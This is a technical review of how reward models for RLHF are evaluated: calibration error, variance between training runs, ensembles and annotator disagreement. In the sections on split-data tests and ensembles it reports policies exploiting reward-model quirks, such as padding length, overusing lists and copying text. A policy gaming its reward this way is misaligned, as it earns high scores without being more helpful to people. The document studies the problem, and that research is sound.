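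Bai and colleagues dropped every comparison in which crowdworkers reported the weakest level of preference, so the test set lacks many of the pairs that people found nearly equal. The curve is good evidence that the scores predict definite preferences, but weaker evidence about close calls, which are the cases where Shen and colleagues hoped consistency would be informative.

*Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) found good calibration on a different task, choosing between summaries of Reddit posts. Calibration improved with the size of the reward model and the amount of training data. The main reward model, with 417 million parameters, agreed with only about 62% of the human labels on held-out posts, but it was well calibrated because most of its predicted probabilities were close to 50%.

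(*InfAlign* (2024) calls a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data miscalibrated, which looks like a contradiction but isn't. There, a calibrated score is one that equals the answer's rank among the policy's answers to the same prompt. No human choices enter into it.)

### From calibration to trust in the reward

Bai and colleagues considered their result important because they later used the scores as the reward in reinforcement learning. They argue that if the scores encode the probability that people will prefer an answer, a policy that reliably earns a given reward should beat a reference model at a predictable rate. For instance, a lead of 1 in score corresponds to about 174 points on the Elo scale, the rating system used in chess, and to a win rate of 73%.

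Bai and colleagues state that the argument holds only if the answers resemble those in the training data, the scores lie within the range covered by the calibration study, and the policy's users have preferences like the crowdworkers'. Reinforcement learning makes the first two conditions less likely to hold, because it rewards the policy for finding answers that score higher than those in the data.

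To test the reward model's predictions, Bai and colleagues asked crowdworkers to compare copies of a policy saved at various points in its training. The policy improved, but its Elo gain, measured from the crowdworkers' choices, was much smaller than the reward model had predicted.

Part of the gap arose because the reward model's prediction used existing conversations to which the policy added only the last answer, whereas crowdworkers talked to the policies from the start. When Bai and colleagues scored the crowdworkers' conversations instead, a significant part of the gap disappeared.

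They also point out that score margins may not be additive. Suppose answer A scores 2 points above B, and B scores 2 points above C. The predictions that people prefer A to B 88% of the time and B to C 88% of the time may both be correct. But the 4-point margin between A and C implies a rate of 98%, and the true rate could easily be lower. A policy that has improved through many small steps is exposed to this error.

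Finally, the reward model may have scored the policy's answers inaccurately. Bai and colleagues checked whether the size of the score margins was the problem by recalculating the Elo scores from the reward model's rankings alone. This made little difference, which suggests that rescaling the reward model's scores would not have fixed the prediction. But the check is imperfect, because counting only rankings turns an answer that 60% of people prefer into a certain win, so even a reward model with perfect rankings could overstate a policy's lead.

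### Training against one reward model and scoring with another

Asking crowdworkers to judge every stage of training is slow and expensive, so Bai and colleagues also designed a test that needs no new human comparisons. They split the existing comparison data in half and trained separate reward models on the two halves. They then trained a policy on the scores of a reward model from the first half, and used reward models from the second half to score its answers throughout training. Both scores should rise together if the policy is improving, but only the first model's score should keep rising if the policy is exploiting that model's quirks.

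The researchers ran the test with policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In one set of runs, every policy trained against a 52-billion-parameter reward model. In another, each policy trained against a reward model of its own size. Each reward model's scores include an arbitrary constant, so the researchers first subtracted the model's average score on a fixed set of held-out examples.

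At first, the reward model used for training and the independent one gave the policy similar average scores, but the scores later separated. In the runs with the largest reward models, the one used for training began to give higher average scores after about 150,000 training samples. Larger reward models were more robust than smaller ones.

The split test is a consistency check between reward models trained on different data. When their scores diverge, at least one of the models has gone wrong. Agreement is less informative, and Bai and colleagues warn that the results are "not conclusive" because both models may fail in the same way. There is good reason to expect this here, since the two halves of the data came from the same pool of crowdworkers and only the last stage of the models' training used different data. Gleave and Irving had a similar problem with groups of reward models built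 from a single language model. Disagreement within a group was only weakly related to the size of its errors, with a rank correlation of 0.36 at best, and they suspect that the members were too alike.

The cap on answer length in these runs also limits how far the figure of 150,000 samples generalises. The policy's answers could be at most 32 tokens long, or roughly 25 words. This left little room for padding, so the test could hardly have shown what happens when both reward models favour length.

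### When both answers score highly

Bai and colleagues expected good answers to be harder to tell apart than bad ones. To check, they computed accuracy only on pairs in which both answers scored above a threshold, and then raised the threshold. Accuracy fell as it rose. They give three reasons:

- Telling sophisticated answers apart may be a more difficult task that requires a more capable reward model.
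- The training data contain few very good answers, so the reward model has had less chance to learn the differences between them.
- Two answers that both score highly have similar scores, so the pair is closer than a random one.

The third reason is compatible with perfect calibration. A calibrated reward model that predicts 55% on close pairs should be right on only 55% of them, so its accuracy would drop on such pairs. The first two reasons could also leave calibration intact, provided the reward model became less confident as it became less accurate. Bai and colleagues later write that their reward models become less calibrated at higher scores, but establishing this would take a separate calibration curve for the high-scoring pairs, not just the accuracy plot.

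The drop matters to a developer in either case, because a policy late in training produces mostly high-scoring answers. The final reward model got 74% of pairs right on answers from Anthropic's starting models, 70% on answers from best-of-N sampling and 67% on answers from policies already trained with reinforcement learning. Bai and colleagues therefore expected diminishing returns from further training against a fixed reward model.

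Anthropic addressed this by collecting more human comparisons. About once a week, it gave crowdworkers the newest policies, added their choices to the data and trained new reward models. To test this approach, it trained two policies, each using about 44,000 comparisons. One dataset contained only answers from the starting models, and the other was an even mixture that also included answers from best-of-N sampling and the newer policies. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixture. So even reward models that began well calibrated needed new human comparisons as the policy changed, although a proxy is supposed to avoid the expense of collecting them.

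### Whose choices the scores predict

Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers made the same choice on only about 63% of roughly 320 test pairs, where chance would give 50%. Bai and colleagues call this agreement poor compared with earlier projects such as InstructGPT. They suspect that the sample was unusually hard, because their reward model's accuracy on it was several points lower than on the full test set. The sample is also small, so the figure is uncertain by about 5 points either way. The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did.

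Recruitment may have contributed, because Bai and colleagues chose crowdworkers mainly for the quality and variety of their writing and did not screen them for agreement. They told crowdworkers that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect much fact-checking, and crowdworkers often preferred answers with broken web links.

*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) also suggests that Anthropic's dataset may have noisier labels than some others. (This is Judy Hanwen Shen, not the Shen of Contrast Instructions.) The researchers reversed some of the labels in four preference datasets, including Anthropic's, and trained reward models on the results. As the share of reversed labels grew, predictions moved more quickly towards 50% for Anthropic's dataset than for some of the others.

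A reward model can be perfectly calibrated to one group and badly calibrated to another. A model that predicted every crowdworker's choice correctly and with certainty would have an ECE of zero against the crowdworkers. If researchers agreed with the crowdworkers on 63% of pairs, the model's ECE against the researchers would be 0.37, because it would be 100% confident but match their choices 63% of the time. Some of that gap surely reflects taste, and researchers can be wrong too. But the difference between a quick choice and a careful one matters more on questions that have correct answers.

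Bai and colleagues tested their reward models on a set of comparisons about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. They measured 86% accuracy, well above the average human score of 75% that another team had reported. But the largest model was confidently wrong on three examples, all involving honesty. In each, it preferred a thorough, well-written but misleading answer to a better one that admitted ignorance.

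The worst error concerned a request to explain US presidential elections. The better answer was an apology for not knowing and a suggestion to use Google. The other gave several paragraphs on the Electoral College, including the false claims that there are 270 electors (there are 538) and that a candidate needs 250 of them to win (a candidate needs 270). The reward model strongly preferred the second answer.

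The reward model's error has two possible explanations, which call for different remedies. Anthropic's researchers had written the misleading answer, while the reward model's training data contained only answers written by language models. Bai and colleagues suggest that this unfamiliar kind of text may have caused the error. In that case, the model's calibration had failed outside the training distribution, and more varied data could help. Alternatively, the reward model may have correctly predicted which answer crowdworkers would choose. An admission of ignorance is not very helpful, and someone who doesn't look up the number of electors has little reason to reject the longer answer. In that case, better calibration to the same crowdworkers would not correct the error. Bai and colleagues do not report crowdworkers' votes on the example, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

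More recent evidence suggests that the choice of raters still matters. *Whose Gold?* (2026) uses MultiPref, a dataset with labels from both ordinary crowdworkers and screened experts. Three language model judges all agreed with the crowdworkers' majority more often than with the experts', by 3.7 to 6.9 percentage points. Both groups' labels produced the same ranking of a set of models, so the disagreements largely cancelled out there, but they don't cancel out for a reward model because it learns from the individual labels.

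### Computing calibration error on preference pairs

Preference datasets usually store each pair with the chosen answer first, which makes it easy to calculate ECE wrongly, as Shen, Sharma and Qin explain. If an evaluator takes the predicted probability of the chosen answer as the reward model's confidence, every prediction above 50% counts as correct and every prediction below 50% counts as wrong. Predictions near 80% then have an accuracy of 100%, and those near 20% have an accuracy of zero. ECE can be zero only if every probability is exactly 0 or 1, so a reward model that gave every chosen answer a probability of 0 would have zero ECE despite getting every pair wrong.

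For example, suppose a reward model assigns a probability of 80% to one answer in each of 100 pairs. If people chose that answer, the stored prediction is 0.8 and the accuracy in that bin is 1. If they chose the other answer, the stored prediction is 0.2 and the accuracy in that bin is 0. The gap is 0.2 in both cases, so the ECE is 0.20 regardless of how often people chose the answer the model rated more likely.

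There are two ways to fix this. In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) bin the pairs by the reward model's confidence in the answer it scores higher. In the example, all 100 pairs go into the bin at 0.8, and the evaluator compares 0.8 with the share of pairs in which people chose the higher-scored answer. Shen, Sharma and Qin instead enter every pair twice, once in each order. The bin at 0.8 then holds 100 entries for the higher-scored answers, and the bin at 0.2 holds 100 entries for the lower-scored ones.

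| People chose the favourite in | ECE, chosen answer always first | ECE, by confidence in the favourite | ECE, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 of 100 pairs | 0.20 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 65 of 100 pairs | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 50 of 100 pairs | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The two corrections give the same ECE. Counting both orders has the small advantage that a plot covers the whole range from 0 to 1. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for estimating reward models' uncertainty, counts both orders. Anthropic's 2022 plot avoided the problem because it used the margin between the higher-scored and lower-scored answers, which amounts to binning by confidence in the higher-scored answer.

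### How worse reward models can get a lower error

Even when calculated correctly, a low ECE can be a sign of bad training data. Shen, Sharma and Qin trained a reward model from the 7-billion-parameter language model Llama 2 on UltraFeedback, a dataset labeled by a language model. The reward model's ECE on the RewardBench benchmark was 0.183 with the original training labels, but fell to 0.086 when they reversed 30% of those labels at random.

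Reversing 30% of the labels moves the share favouring either answer closer to 50%. If 95% of the original labels for some kind of pair favour the first answer, the share after the reversal is 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 5%, or 68%. No kind of pair can now have a share above 70% or below 30%, so a reward model that fits the labels makes less confident predictions. The original reward model was evidently overconfident on RewardBench, so this loss of confidence improved its calibration. Temperature scaling could also have reduced its confidence, without reversing any labels.

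The noise reduced accuracy less than one might expect. On held-out UltraFeedback pairs, the reward model kept 93.6% of its original accuracy. A developer who selected reward models by ECE would still have picked the one trained on corrupted labels. At a reversal rate of 50%, the labels contain no information, so all predictions are about 50% and the ECE approaches zero.

LeVine and colleagues found a similar pattern when they damaged the answers themselves, by randomly replacing, inserting or deleting words in human-labelled summaries before scoring them with a public reward model. With light damage, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so calibration got worse. With heavy damage, confidence fell too, and the ECE ended up better than on the intact summaries even though the reward model was much less accurate. They concede that the human labels may no longer apply to such garbled text. Translating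 the summaries into French, Spanish or German had an effect like light damage, lowering accuracy from 72.3% to 65.7% and raising ECE from 0.145 to 0.200. Calibration may also worsen as a policy trains, since its answers gradually move away from the reward model's training data while remaining fluent enough to get confident scores.

Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) report ECE in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* but use the Brier score and log-loss to decide which reward is better, because a constant prediction can have an ECE of zero.

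## Repeated training: do reward models trained on the same data agree?

Unlike calibration, between-run variance can be measured without human preference labels beyond those in the training data. If the models rank a pair of responses differently, some of them must be wrong about it, but agreement doesn't prove that they are right. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (Wang, Zheng et al., 2024) used the agreement of ten reward models to judge the human labels themselves.

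### Ten models vote on each label

Wang and colleagues trained the ten models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, shuffling the order of the pairs each time. For each pair, they took each model's score margin d_m between the answer the crowdworker chose and the one the crowdworker rejected. They then calculated the mean and standard deviation of the ten margins:

μ = (1/10) Σ d_m, s = √[(1/10) Σ (d_m − μ)²].

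They call the mean margin the preference strength. It is positive when the models, on average, side with the crowdworker. For about 25% of the training pairs it was negative, even though the models had trained on those very labels. Three of their examples show the range:

| Request | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Mean margin | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How to study efficiently for a test | "That's a tough one." | A paragraph of study advice | −5.86 | 0.75 |
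| Help with an outdoor running routine | Asks what kind of running | Asks what kind of program | 0.0027 | 0.22 |
| A singer's home address | A refusal | An address in Los Angeles | 9.16 | 0.99 |

In the first example, all ten models must have scored the crowdworker's choice below the other response. In any set of ten numbers, none can be more than three standard deviations from the mean, so the highest possible margin is −5.86 + 3 × 0.75, or −3.61. Even at that margin, the Bradley-Terry probability of the crowdworker's choice is 2.6%.

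Most readers would agree with the models here, since "That's a tough one" doesn't answer the question. But they would have to read the answers to judge this, because the ten scores alone can't distinguish a bad label from a bias the models share. Ten models that had all learned to favor thorough answers could just as unanimously score a fluent but false answer above an admission of ignorance, as Anthropic's reward model did with an account of US presidential elections.

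A higher standard deviation doesn't necessarily mean that the models disagree about which response is better. When Wang and colleagues sorted the training pairs by preference strength into 20 groups, the standard deviation was lowest in the middle groups and rose at both ends. They suggest that the models agree less on strong preferences and on badly wrong labels, but the differences may only be in scale. If one training run produces margins 10% larger than another on every pair, the two will differ most on the pairs with the largest margins, even if they rank every pair the same way. In the first and last examples the standard deviation is 13% and 11% of the mean, which would fit this explanation.

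A low standard deviation doesn't mean the ranking is stable. The running example has the lowest standard deviation of the three, but its mean is so close to zero that another training run could easily reverse the order. The address example has the highest, yet no model's margin can be below 6.19. A developer who looked for pairs with low between-run variance would mostly find pairs whose two responses the models score about equally. The size of the mean relative to the standard deviation is more informative, though it doesn't show whether people would agree with one another about the pair.

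### Checking the votes against GPT-4

To test whether preference strength identifies wrong labels, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 label the validation pairs, which the reward models had not trained on. They sorted the pairs by strength into groups of 500. GPT-4 agreed with the human label on 95.6% of pairs in the group with the highest strength, 54.4% in the group with strength near zero and 16.4% in the group with the lowest strength. It therefore agreed with the reward models on about five-sixths of the pairs in the lowest group.

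This is good evidence that the mean margin predicts GPT-4's choices, but weaker evidence about between-run variance, because the sorting used only the mean. A single well-calibrated reward model should show a similar pattern, since large margins are supposed to mean near-certain choices. GPT-4 may also share some of the reward models' biases, such as a preference for longer answers.

Wang and colleagues also divided the training data into ten groups by strength and trained a new reward model on each. Models trained on either of the two lowest groups did worse than chance on the validation set, those trained on the next two scored about 50%, and the rest did well. Reversing the labels in the two lowest groups improved the results. A bias shared by most crowdworkers would produce the same pattern even if the labels in those groups were correct. For example, if most crowdworkers favoured long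 answers, the pairs in which someone chose a short one would end up in the lowest groups. A reward model trained on those pairs would learn to favour short answers and fail on validation labels from the same crowdworkers.

When trained on the full dataset, the standard reward model matched the original validation labels better than the models trained on corrected labels. Wang and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to noise, and report that the corrected models were more stable on GPT-4's labels. GPT-4-turbo also judged the resulting policies considerably better on harmful prompts, with a smaller gain on helpful ones. So the case for the correction depends heavily on trusting GPT-4 over the crowdworkers.

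A later comparison was less favourable to reversing labels. Yeh and Li (2025), in *Clean First, Align Later*, trained eight reward models with different random seeds on each of four datasets and averaged their margins. They then removed the pairs with the lowest averages or reversed their labels, trying shares from 10% to 40% and reporting the best result. As an alternative, they removed pairs whose labels a majority of six different public reward models rejected. Finally, they trained Llama 3 8B on the cleaned data using DPO, a method that learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model, and scored its answers with a reference reward:

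| Treatment | Anthropic | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Eight retrained models, labels reversed | 5.25 | 4.11 | 6.13 | 5.21 |
| Eight retrained models, pairs removed | 6.33 | 3.89 | 6.48 | 6.53 |
| Six public models, pairs removed | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |

Reversing the labels lowered the score on three datasets, including the Anthropic data that Wang and colleagues had used. If most of those labels had been wrong, reversing them should have raised the score. The six public models did best on all four datasets, perhaps because models with different origins make different mistakes. They may also have shared some preferences with the reference reward.

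### Equal accuracy, different choices

Eisenstein and colleagues varied more than the order of the data. For each model size, they pretrained five language models from scratch on ordinary text, changing only the random seed. They then trained five reward models from each, again with different seeds, for a total of 25 per task. On held-out pairs like those in training, the largest reward models, with 3 billion parameters, averaged 71.4% accuracy for summaries of Reddit posts and 69.2% for Anthropic's helpfulness data. The standard deviations were only 0.8 and 0.6 points, so the models looked interchangeable when compared by accuracy.

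They were not interchangeable in use. The table shows how often two of the 3-billion-parameter models picked the same answer in best-of-N, depending on whether they came from the same pretrained language model:

| Answers to choose from | Summaries, same pretraining | Summaries, different pretraining | Helpfulness, same pretraining | Helpfulness, different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 86% | 78% | 86% | 81% |
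| 4 | 74% | 62% | 75% | 67% |
| 16 | 57% | 40% | 55% | 44% |
| 32 | 50% | 32% | 47% | 35% |

Reward models from different pretraining seeds disagreed about which of 16 answers was best more than half the time, at every model size. They still agreed much more often than the 6% or so expected by chance. Some of the disagreement is probably harmless, since the top two answers may be nearly equal in quality.

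Some of the disagreement between reward models seems harmful. When a 3-billion-parameter reward model picked the best of 64 summaries, it scored the winner 2.21 points above the average for a single sample. The gain was 1.96 points when scored by models with the same pretraining, and 1.68 when scored by models with different pretraining. Picking the highest of many scores favours answers that the model overrates, so the gain should be smaller under other models. It shrank less under the models with the same pretraining, which suggests that they overrated some of the same answers. As reinforcement learning went on, the reward models' rankings of the policy's answers became less correlated, especially when the penalty on drift was weak.

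Overall accuracy can also hide instability on close comparisons. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), reward models trained with five different random seeds varied by about 0.011 in overall score on RewardBench 2, but by 0.072 on its Ties section. The paper interprets this as sensitivity to the seed when preferences differ only subtly. Across repeated training runs with the same seed, scores on Ties varied by only 0.008, so hardware accounted for little of the variation between seeds.

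### Why averaging leaves shared errors in place

If reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores should cancel some of those mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues tested this with groups of five models. When a single 3-billion-parameter model picked the best of 64 summaries, its choice beat an ordinary sample 85.3% of the time, according to a larger reward model trained on the same data. Averaging five models that shared a pretraining seed raised this to 87.3%, and averaging five with different pretraining seeds raised it to 90.0%.

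Averaging also reduced overoptimisation in reinforcement learning but did not eliminate it. In one comparison on the helpfulness task, the penalty on drift was halved, which let the policy optimise harder. With a single small reward model, the larger model's score for the policy fell from 1.03 to −0.35. With the average of five small models from different pretraining seeds, it fell from 1.75 to 1.22.

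The reason is that the models shared some errors. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers were lists. After reinforcement learning, lists made up about 50% of answers from policies trained on the average reward and from those trained on three of its five member models. Summaries doubled in length under the averaged reward and copied much longer passages from the original post. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that a policy can learn to produce outputs far from the training data, where all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

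A standard formula shows how quickly the benefit of averaging runs out. If each of M models has errors with variance v, and the errors of any two models have correlation ρ, the variance of the average error is

v · (ρ + (1 − ρ)/M).

If each reward model's error has variance v and any two models' errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models reduces the variance to 0.6v, and no number of models can reduce it below 0.5v. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the same point about judges, since an extra judge adds less information when its errors are correlated with the others'. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) gives a mathematical guarantee for averaging, but the guarantee requires unbiased reward models, and the paper warns that models fine-tuned from the same base may develop correlated errors.

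Some of these shared errors come from the language model that a developer starts with. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared two reward models that one developer had trained on the same preference data, one starting from Google's Gemma and the other from Meta's Llama. They had each model score one-word answers to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The Gemma version gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the Llama version to variations of "Freedom". They found similar differences across ten leading reward models and in ones they trained themselves with identical data and settings. A developer who retrained only the Gemma version would see stable scores and could easily mistake the bias toward "Love" for a human preference.

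### Why the variance of raw scores misleads

The variance of raw scores counts arbitrary offsets between reward models as disagreement, whereas the variance of the margin ignores them.

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024), in *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, measured both with ten reward models on the four sections of RewardBench. The scores were on a scale from 1 to 20:

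| Section | Median variance of the preferred answer's score | Mean variance of that score | Mean variance of the margin | Median variance of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 3.81 | 4.22 | 2.37 | 1.38 |
| Chat-Hard | 4.53 | 4.95 | 0.80 | 0.24 |
| Safety | 5.14 | 5.56 | 1.56 | 0.85 |
| Reasoning | 4.44 | 4.71 | 0.09 | 0.01 |

The models seem to disagree more on Reasoning than on Chat when compared by raw scores, but far less when compared by margins. If two answers' scores varied independently and equally, the variance of the margin would be twice that of a single score, or about 9.4 on Reasoning. The actual variance is 0.09, so about 99% of the variance cancels out.

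Banerjee and colleagues conclude that the models' preferences are much more consistent on Reasoning. This is plausible, but consistency also depends on the size of the margins, which the variances don't show. A variance of 0.09 is a standard deviation of 0.3, so the ranking would practically never change if the average margin were 3, but it would reverse in more than a third of runs if the average margin were 0.1 and the variation were normally distributed. Reporting how often the models rank each pair the same way would show whether the conclusion is right.

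The ten models also had more in common than models retrained in the usual way. According to the paper's appendix, they were ten linear output layers, each with only 2,048 adjustable weights, on one shared copy of Gemma 2B that the researchers had already trained on preferences and then frozen. The figures therefore probably understate how much fully retrained models would disagree.

Between-run variance can still be useful as a warning during training. Banerjee and colleagues adjusted each score by subtracting a baseline and dividing by the variance across models, so that uncertain scores had less influence on the policy. They used a new set of 20 output layers on Llama 3.2 1B, with one supplying the reward and the other 19 the variance. For a policy based on Qwen2.5-7B, the chance of scoring below the starting model on a reference reward fell from 28–64% to 5–7%, depending on how far the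 policy could drift. The gains were smaller for Pythia-1.4B, and absent at one of the five drift limits. In a separate simulation, estimating the variance from only three models was worse than ignoring it.

### Accuracy and calibration together

*RewardUQ* compares four ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty:

- 20 small neural networks that read the output of one frozen language model
- eight sets of lightweight adapters, each of which modifies all the layers of the language model
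- a DPO-trained policy that also serves as a reward model, scored 20 times with different parts of its final layer randomly switched off
- a single linear output layer with a statistical formula for the uncertainty of its weights

Each method gives every answer a score and an interval around it. A prediction counts as confident if the intervals of the two answers don't overlap. The main measure rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident mistakes. If w is the pairwise accuracy, and CT and CF are the shares of all pairs with confident correct and confident false predictions, it is

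CT / (w + 0.2(1 − w)) − CF / ((1 − w) + 0.2w).

For example, suppose a reward model gets 80 of 100 pairs right, 40 of them confidently, and makes four confident mistakes. Its score is 0.48 − 0.11, or about 0.37.

Arbitrary offsets can distort this measure because the intervals surround individual scores, not the margin. If the standard deviation is 2.1, typical of the raw scores on Reasoning above, intervals of two standard deviations either side overlap unless the margin exceeds 8.4, even if every model gives the same margin. For the two ensemble methods, the researchers therefore added Eisenstein and colleagues' loss term, which pulls each pair's scores towards a sum of zero. They call this a crucial step that others often overlook.

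The researchers trained models with up to 32 billion parameters on three preference datasets and tested them on RewardBench. The linear layer did best in most settings but fell behind the 20 small networks when the training data came from UltraFeedback. Model size and the choice of starting model mattered most. Starting from a language model already tuned as a reward model improved both accuracy and the share of confident correct predictions. Gains on the main measure shrank as models grew, which the researchers attribute to overconfidence.

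The methods differed much less in calibration. In the two model sizes the researchers examined most closely, all four methods had an ECE below 0.1, and the smaller models' predictions clustered around 50%. ECE alone would have given a developer little reason to prefer one method to another, even though the methods clearly differed in how often they were confidently right.

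## Diverging preferences: scores where annotators disagree

Most preference datasets store one label per pair, so an evaluator can't tell whether annotators agreed on the pairs a reward model scores confidently. Zhang, Wang and colleagues addressed this in *Diverging Preferences* (2024, published at ICML 2025) by releasing the individual votes behind two datasets whose creators had published only combined labels. They found that reward models were about as confident on pairs where annotators disagreed as on pairs where they agreed.

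### How often annotators disagree, and why

MultiPref has about 10,000 preference pairs. Four annotators judged each pair, choosing the better answer or declaring a tie, and marked each preference as slight or significant. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators rated each answer's helpfulness from 1 to 5. Zhang and colleagues treated a one-point difference between an annotator's two ratings as a slight preference and a larger one as significant. The original public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out the examples with high disagreement, so accuracy measured on it is probably higher than it would be on the full data.

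A pair counts as diverging if annotators preferred different answers and at least one of them had a significant preference. This was true of 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

Zhang and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which compares the disagreement between annotators with what chance would produce. They use the quadratically weighted version, which squares the distance between two answers. On a five-step scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", annotators one step apart have a squared disagreement of 1, and annotators at opposite ends have one of 16. Then

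κ = 1 − (average squared disagreement) / (average squared disagreement expected by chance),

where "by chance" means that annotators give the same mix of answers but without regard to the pair in front of them. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It was 0.268 for MultiPref and 0.389 for HelpSteer2, so the squared disagreement was still 73% and 61% of the chance level.

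To find out why annotators disagreed, Zhang and colleagues read samples of diverging pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories. A pair can have several causes. The most common, leaving aside refusals, were these:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Layout, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt, with each answer reading it differently | 20% | 22% |
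| Aesthetic taste, as in poems | 14% | 22% |
| Technical depth | 10% | 10% |
| Factual errors and other faults | 14% | 24% |

In one MultiPref pair, someone asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer goes through the factors to consider in 356 words, and the other is 53 words long. Singhal and colleagues found that longer answers win slightly more often on average, but this average doesn't show that some people reliably want the shorter one.

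Zhang and colleagues conclude that taste and unclear prompts influenced over 75% of the disagreements, and that treating disagreement as noise is therefore a mistake. Three researchers classified the causes using their own judgement, and they agreed only moderately on the full set of causes for each pair (κ of 0.59 and 0.58).

Evidence from summarisation, by contrast, suggests that much disagreement is noise. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) report that when OpenAI's researchers compared summaries of Reddit posts in 2020, they agreed on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% after discussing them. Discussion should not remove settled differences of taste so easily, so many of the original disagreements were probably oversights, although some researchers may have given in.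 A summary can also be checked against its source, while advice about necklaces can't. The proportion of disagreement that is noise therefore probably depends on the task.

### What a calibrated reward model should predict

Suppose 60 of 100 people prefer answer A to answer B. The matching Bradley-Terry margin is ln(0.6 / 0.4), or about 0.41. A reward model with this margin describes the population correctly, yet it will match the label of a randomly chosen person only 60% of the time. No reward model can expect to do better on that pair. If p_i is the share of people who prefer A in pair i, the highest accuracy a reward model can expect against single labels is

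average over pairs of max(p_i, 1 − p_i).

Good and bad reward models are also harder to tell apart on contested pairs. On a 60–40 pair, picking the majority's choice is only 10 points more accurate than guessing, compared with 50 points on a unanimous pair.

Accuracy ignores the size of the margin. If 60% of annotators prefer response A, a reward model that predicts 80% for A has an expected accuracy of 60%, the same as one that predicts 60%, but its expected Bradley-Terry loss is 0.78 instead of 0.67.

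Majority labels encourage this kind of overconfidence. When three annotators vote on a 60–40 pair, A wins 65% of the time, and with five it wins 68%. With a thousand annotators, A would almost always win, and a reward model trained on the result would learn to predict nearly 100%. Collecting more votes makes the label more likely to match the majority's preference, but the label doesn't record the size of that majority.

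If every training run learns the same error from the same labels, retraining won't reveal it. The margin may be 1.4 in every run when it should be 0.41. Shen and colleagues noticed in 2023 that scores vary more on close comparisons, but consistent scores on these comparisons can also be wrong.

### Confident scores on contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley-Terry reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct, using either the majority label for each pair or every annotator's label as a separate example. The table shows the average probability that each model gave to the answer it scored higher, so the lowest possible figure is 50%. The last row shows accuracy against the annotators' individual labels.

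| Test pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, all labels | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No annotator opposed the majority's choice | 78.6% | 66.9% | 75.1% | 71.8% |
| Most annotators called it a tie | 66.3% | 58.0% | 67.3% | 63.1% |
| Diverging | 79.8% | 66.3% | 72.2% | 67.8% |
| Diverging, with significant preferences on both sides | 82.0% | 69.0% | 73.1% | 69.4% |
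| All pairs | 76.2% | 64.7% | 72.5% | 68.8% |
| Accuracy | 66.3% | 64.8% | 68.3% | 67.8% |

The models were less confident on ties, so their confidence partly reflected whether two answers were about equally good. But on MultiPref they were as confident on diverging pairs as on pairs where annotators agreed, and they were most confident where annotators had significant preferences in opposite directions. On HelpSteer2, confidence was only 2 to 4 points lower on diverging pairs.

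Equal confidence on agreed and diverging pairs can be correct, because four votes are a small sample. If every pair split 80–20 in the wider population, about 41% of pairs would still get four identical votes and the rest would look divided. A perfect reward model would predict 80% for all of them. Equal confidence is therefore a fault only if something in the text of a pair indicates that people will disagree about it. The experiments with distributional reward models described below suggest that something does.

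The last two rows of the table concern calibration. On MultiPref, the model trained on majority labels had an average confidence about 10 points above its accuracy. Training on all labels brought the two within 0.1 points of each other, if both figures cover the same comparisons. But this second model was hardly more confident about pairs on which annotators agreed than about those on which they disagreed. A developer who compared only the averages would miss this and think the model well calibrated.

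Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, tested a popular public reward model against estimates of a population's preferences. Three annotators guessed how many people out of ten would prefer each answer in 150 pairs from six datasets. The model's predictions had a Pearson correlation of 0.802 with these guesses on the 44 pairs whose prompt had a single correct answer, but 0.572 on the 106 pairs whose prompt allowed several. The average error also grew, from 16 percentage points to 26. Some of the drop in correlation could arise because preference shares on contested pairs bunch around 50%, which lowers a correlation even if the errors stay the same size. On open-ended prompts from datasets the model had not trained on, the correlation was 0.251.

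### Whether to train on contested pairs

A developer might respond by training only on pairs that people agree about. Gooding and Mansoor tried this with the OpenAI summaries, where some pairs had many votes. Voters split 11 to 11 between two summaries of a post about planning a road trip, but voted 22 to 0 for one of the two summaries of a post about dating a married man. The researchers trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each of four sets of 2,000 pairs: those with the highest agreement, those with the lowest agreement, a spread of agreement levels, and a random selection.

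The spread gave the highest accuracy on 1,267 randomly chosen test pairs, and the low-agreement set gave by far the lowest. This makes sense because the label of an evenly split pair is close to random. High agreement also has a drawback, because unanimous pairs usually contain one obviously bad answer, and a reward model can learn to choose correctly from superficial signs.

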